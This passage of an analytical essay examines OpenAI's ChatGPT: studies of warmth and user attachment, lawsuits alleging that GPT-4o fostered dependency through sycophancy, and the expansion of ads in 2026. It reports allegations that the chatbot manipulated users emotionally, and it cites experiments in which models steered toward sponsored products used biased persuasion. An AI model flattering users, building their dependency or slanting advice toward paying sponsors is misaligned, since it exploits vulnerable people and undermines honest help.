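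The trial can't establish that heavy use caused the loneliness. The researchers randomized the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

The trial randomized warmth, and the results don't fit the simplest criticism of OpenAI. Both the expressive and the neutral voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence. That advantage faded among heavy users, especially those with the neutral voice, so the expressive voice did not do worse than the neutral one. The trial didn't compare people with and without memory, and it took place before OpenAI expanded memory in April 2025.

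Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing warmth itself in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted a language model's internals to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, then ran randomized trials with 3,532 people. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet showed growing signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. The month of use had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced more attachment than the most extreme ones. This is the best evidence that a companionable manner can cause attachment, although the model was not ChatGPT.

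In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With the 800 million weekly users it claimed that month, that would be about 1.2 million people, though the estimate doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT had harmed.

### The lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. In their complaint, quoted by Fortune (2025), they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependency. The features they list include humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy and a memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details". Adam began talking to ChatGPT in September 2024, and OpenAI did not expand the memory feature until the month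 he died, so the memory in question was mostly the older list of saved details.

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Their lawyer Jay Edelson told TIME that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". He was referring to changes in OpenAI's instructions for ChatGPT. In 2022 the company told the chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm. By the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, it was telling the chatbot not to "change or quit the conversation", while still forbidding it to encourage self-harm. One innocent explanation for this change is that a person in distress may be worse off if the chatbot cuts them off.

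OpenAI denies responsibility. According to the Wikipedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company says that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years, had sought information elsewhere and had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times. In a statement to Futurism about the amended suit, a spokesperson expressed sympathy for the family, said that minors "deserve strong protections", and cited crisis hotlines, break reminders and the routing of sensitive conversations to safer models.

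Other families and users have made similar allegations. Fortune (2025) reported that seven suits filed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings. In the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff alleges that GPT-4o used intimate information about his mental state "to keep him hooked". The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI intentionally made the model imitate human affectations. These passages criticize the product's design and do not rely on Altman's Senate testimony.

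Eight state attorneys general joined the litigation against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The states also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency.

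None of this yet proves motive. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 of the California cases and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). *Case Update*, from the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs, notes that the court found common questions of law and fact. In April a federal judge allowed a separate suit over a murder-suicide to proceed (The Answer San Diego). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December that the families were still finding out whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. If the cases go further, the plaintiffs may obtain internal records of why OpenAI chose these designs, which would be better evidence about Altman's claim than the designs themselves.

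### Wanted warmth, and limits on it

Many people want a chatbot that is pleasant and remembers them. A patient who sees the same doctor for ten years because the doctor knows her history is not a victim of engagement tactics. The subscribers who asked for GPT-4o back said plainly what they liked about it, and it would be condescending to call their preference a symptom. But people can want something without being better off with it, as happened in the trials by Kirk and colleagues.

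OpenAI has added some safeguards, including a break reminder in August 2025 that users can dismiss to keep chatting. That October, it added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to the Model Spec. The section discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot, even when they see it as a companion.

OpenAI places tighter limits on ChatGPT for teenagers. In September 2025 it introduced Quiet Hours, which let parents block access at set times, and by January 2026 it was using software in most markets to predict which users were under 18. In August 2026 it launched a separate version for users it identifies as 13 to 17. This version has stricter rules on self-harm and sexual content, and OpenAI bars it from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user. In *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure*, Tangermann (2026) judged from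 early impressions that the teen version was unlikely to improve matters much.

Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argued that by making the teen version, OpenAI admitted that it knows how to remove harmful features and leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. He is right that the company can change how humanlike ChatGPT seems, so the adult version's manner is a choice, but he has not shown that profit explains that choice. OpenAI's stated reason is that adults should decide for themselves, and its settings let them turn the warmth down as well as up.

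## Advertising in ChatGPT from 2026

ChatGPT carried no ads in 2023, when Altman told the Senate that it differed from ad-supported social media, but he would not promise Senator Booker that it never would carry them. Over the next three years he went from being reluctant about ads to accepting them, and by late 2026 OpenAI was selling ads in 89 countries.

### From "last resort" to launch

In 2024 Altman told an audience at Harvard that he thought of ads as a "last resort" for OpenAI. He probably said this in May, when he gave a public talk at the university, though a timeline in Digiday, a trade publication about media and marketing, implies October. Digiday dates a softer remark, "I'm not totally against ads", to July 2025.

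In May 2025 OpenAI recruited Fidji Simo from the grocery delivery company Instacart to run its applications. She had previously spent a decade at Meta, where she led the launch of ads in Facebook's news feed. On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced, in a post under Simo's name, that it would test ads in the United States on the free plan and on Go, a subscription costing $8 a month.

The launch broke no promise to the Senate, but it fits poorly with the description of advertising as a "last resort". A last resort is what a company tries after its other plans have failed, and Simo described OpenAI's subscription and enterprise businesses as "already strong" in her post.

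OpenAI showed the first ads in ChatGPT on 9 February. In March it announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in May it added plans for the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. It began launching ads in 31 European markets on 24 August, according to O'Sullivan's *ChatGPT free for everyone but with advertising* (2026). OpenAI's post of 21 October, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, gives totals of 89 countries, over 100,000 advertisers and 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports a total of 83 countries, but it also gives 63 for September, and adding 26 to that makes 89.

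The Information counted only 20,000 advertisers in late August. On August 31, OpenAI opened Ads Manager, its self-service site for buying ads, to businesses in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. It also began selling ads by the click as well as by the thousand views.

Revenue has grown just as quickly. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a research paper on sponsored recommendations, cites a reported pace of roughly $100 million a year within six weeks of the pilot's start. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the annual pace at $1 billion on 31 August. In early December Friar, the finance chief, said it had been $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Each figure is a full-year estimate based on a shorter period, and the pace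 around Cyber Monday may not last. A full year at $3 billion would still be less than a tenth of the $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI projected for 2026.

### How ChatGPT selects an ad

Adults on the free and Go plans see ads, while subscribers to Plus, Pro and the business plans do not. OpenAI also shows no ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom its software predicts to be under 18. Ads normally appear below the answer, labeled as sponsored. In October OpenAI introduced a visual ad format that appears while ChatGPT is generating an image.

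EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the ad system finds possible ads. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses both to look up ads. A specially trained language model also interprets the conversation and selects candidates. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) explains that an auction then determines which ad appears. The ad system runs separately from the system that writes the answer, so a fault in the ad system doesn't delay the reply.

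At the launch in February, OpenAI wrote that if several advertisers matched a chat, it would show the most relevant one first. Ad auctions usually also consider how much each advertiser will pay.

The current conversation has the most influence on which ads ChatGPT shows. In OpenAI's example, someone researching recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, past chats, memory and earlier reactions to ads can also influence the choice if the user has personalization on. Choosing ads from what ChatGPT remembers about a person is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2023 written testimony, which said that the company did not use people's data to build profiles for advertising.

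Advertisers can describe the conversations they want to appear in. They can also upload a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI checks against its users. Cox (2026) tested the system for the technology news site 404 Media by buying two ads that warned readers "ChatGPT isn't private". His article, *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, reports that an advertiser needs at least 25,000 matches to aim ads at the people on a list. With fewer matches, the advertiser can use the list only to exclude people.

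OpenAI told Cox that it usually deletes uploaded files within 24 hours and that being on a list does not by itself cause someone to see an ad. It also said that advertisers cannot see which individuals matched, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026). It did not answer Cox's question about whether it scrambles addresses on upload, as Meta does.

In return for their money, advertisers get totals such as views and clicks. OpenAI does not give them chats, memories or personal details.

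Users can dismiss an ad, delete the data OpenAI uses for ads, or turn off personalization. With personalization off, only the current chat affects which ads they see. People on the free plan can also opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. In Europe, OpenAI began without personalized ads. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that, for users who decline personalization, OpenAI relies on the current topic and limited details such as general location and device type.

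### The principles and what they leave out

OpenAI published five principles for ads with the January announcement. It said ads would support its mission by making AI more accessible and would not influence ChatGPT's answers. It also said it would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them data. Users would control how OpenAI used their data and would always have some way to avoid ads. The company promised not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and to put trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

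OpenAI still cited these principles in October, but the detailed rules had changed. In August it began allowing some health and finance ads, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to OpenAI's ad rules since March. Allowing health ads does not necessarily break the launch rule that kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, because the August change concerned what businesses may advertise rather than where ads appear.

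OpenAI has also softened its description of the placement rule. In February it wrote that ads were "not eligible" to appear near sensitive topics. By October, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company described checks "helping keep ads out of" sensitive or emotionally vulnerable contexts. The newer wording is a weaker commitment, though probably a more realistic one, since no classifier catches every such conversation.

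In September, OpenAI announced a test that moves further from the original format. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, business-sponsored chatbots that people can talk to after clicking an ad. The promise of independent answers applies to ChatGPT, and there is no reason to expect a sponsored agent to be neutral about its sponsor.

OpenAI's promise about time spent does less to limit ad revenue than it would on a video app, where more minutes mean more ads. In ChatGPT an ad comes with an answer, so ad revenue depends on how many answers people request and how many ads they click. Someone who spends ten minutes reading one answer brings in no more than someone who reads it in ten seconds. OpenAI has made no similar promise about the number of messages or about return rate, which its product team was already tracking.

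### What an extra answer is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an answer costs OpenAI 1 cent to produce and one answer in five carries an ad. At $60 per thousand views, about what OpenAI reportedly asked at launch, each view brings in 6 cents. That averages 1.2 cents per answer, a gain of 0.2 cents after costs. At $15 per thousand views, OpenAI loses 0.7 cents per answer.

| Price per thousand views | Income per view | Income per average answer | Result after a cost of 1 cent |
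|---|---|---|---|
| No ads | 0 | 0 | Loss of 1 cent |
| $15 | 1.5 cents | 0.3 cents | Loss of 0.7 cents |
| $60 | 6 cents | 1.2 cents | Gain of 0.2 cents |

With one ad in every five answers, OpenAI breaks even if advertisers pay $50 per thousand views. At $15, it would need ads on two answers in three, or, with ads still on one in five, a cost per answer of no more than 0.3 cents. An extra message on the free plan can therefore become profitable because chips get cheaper or advertisers bid more, even if OpenAI thinks about its users the same way as before.

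Revenue figures suggest that ads so far mostly reduce the cost of serving free users rather than making them profitable. At the annual pace of $2 billion reached before the holidays, ads brought in about 3 cents a week for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. That average includes subscribers and people in countries without ads, so the figure for people who see ads is higher. But if an answer costs about a cent, 3 cents pays for only three answers a week.

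Some conversations earn OpenAI far more ad revenue than others. Kitson (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* that the marketing software company SE Ranking tried 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found ads on 25 to 30 percent of commercial queries. A long talk about loneliness should earn nothing directly if OpenAI's placement rule works. This is a point in the company's favor, because emotional use, which worries its critics most, would then earn the least from ads. Such conversations may still earn money indirectly by bringing people back to ChatGPT, where they may later ask about products.

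Pay-per-click pricing changes the incentive again. OpenAI earns nothing from an ad that people see but don't click, so it has less reason to prolong conversations and more reason to learn what its users want to buy.

Chips were still scarce when ads arrived in ChatGPT. OpenAI gives fewer messages to free users who refuse ads than to those who accept them, which suggests that it still has to ration computing power. But the shortage now gives OpenAI a reason to favor use that brings in money, rather than a reason to want less use, as Altman described in 2023.

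### The objections and OpenAI's replies

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Altman six days after the announcement. Markey (2026) called OpenAI's safeguards important but worried that companies could exploit people's emotional attachment to a chatbot, for instance by making a promotion feel like a friend's recommendation. He also pointed out that OpenAI had denied testing ads only a few weeks earlier. His letter does not mention Altman's testimony.

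OpenAI had said it would keep ads out of a chat about a mental health crisis, but Markey asked whether that chat could influence the ads a person saw later. He requested answers by 12 February. The launch post, published three days before his deadline, answered some of his other questions. It confirmed that OpenAI would use past chats to choose ads and that free users could opt out of seeing ads. It did not rule out letting a chat about a mental health crisis influence later ads.

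Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had been a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned the week the ads began and explained why in an essay for the New York Times. She did not think ads were wrong in themselves, and she expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles. OpenAI had written in January that its commitment to putting users first "won't change", but she worried that a growing ad business would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules, as she believed had happened at Facebook. People had confided in ChatGPT partly because they thought it had nothing to sell them.

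Battelle (2026), who has long written about the search industry, thought the first ads looked harmless in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*. But he worried about OpenAI's statement that it would "evolve" the program with new formats and ways of buying, which he saw as a huge loophole. Within eight months OpenAI had added customer lists, visual ads and Sponsored Agents. These additions broke no promise, because OpenAI had said it would add formats, but Battelle was right about how little the pledges ruled out.

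Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, ran Super Bowl commercials in February in which chatbots interrupted personal advice with sales pitches. The commercials exaggerated what OpenAI had announced, since its ads sit below the answer. Altman called Anthropic "dishonest" and accused it of selling an expensive product to "rich people", according to AIChief's *OpenAI COO expect an evolving ad strategy*.

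Anthropic made a stronger case in writing than in its commercials, arguing that even clearly separate ads would give a company a reason to maximize how long people stay and how often they return. It has promised to keep Claude free of ads, as *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) records. The promise is also good marketing, and Anthropic's subscriptions depend on people coming back too.

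OpenAI's best argument for ads is that they help fund free access. Altman wrote that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the United States. Serving so many free users is expensive, and without ads OpenAI would have to restrict free use further or get the money from subscribers and investors. A student who can't afford $20 a month may well prefer ads to tighter limits.

OpenAI also argues that its business depends on trust. If users caught ChatGPT recommending a worse product because someone had paid, many would leave, including some subscribers who bring in far more money than the ad. This is a good reason to expect OpenAI to avoid obvious bias, but it protects users less against bias they can't notice.

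### Whether OpenAI keeps to its principles

OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed them. It gave no figures. Outsiders have begun to study the ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees them.

The closest experiments on whether advertising influences ChatGPT's answers tested other systems. *Just Ask for a Table* describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much when their operator gently encouraged it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models instructed to persuade used superlatives and emotional language far more often for sponsored products than for the alternatives, and wrote an average of 67 more words about them. These results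 show how easily a company could bias a chatbot, but they are not evidence that OpenAI does, since it says it keeps ads out of the system that writes the answers.

The evidence on privacy is more direct. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, found that businesses advertising on ChatGPT install OpenAI code on their websites. When someone visits, the code sends OpenAI an identifier tied to that person's ChatGPT account, along with details of the page. Buchodi reproduced this on a phone and checked it against traffic from 936 advertisers' trackers. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) notes that the test did not observe the final match on OpenAI's servers. The test therefore shows that OpenAI can connect a person's browsing to their account, but not what it does with the connection.

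None of this contradicts OpenAI's privacy principle as written, because the principle limits what OpenAI gives to advertisers, and here advertisers give data to OpenAI. Markey had asked whether OpenAI would use data from outside ChatGPT to personalize ads. It already does, at least for targeting, through the customer lists that Cox tested.

The promise not to optimize for time spent is the hardest for an outsider to check because, like Altman's statement to Ossoff, it is about motive. Longer sessions after February would not disprove it.
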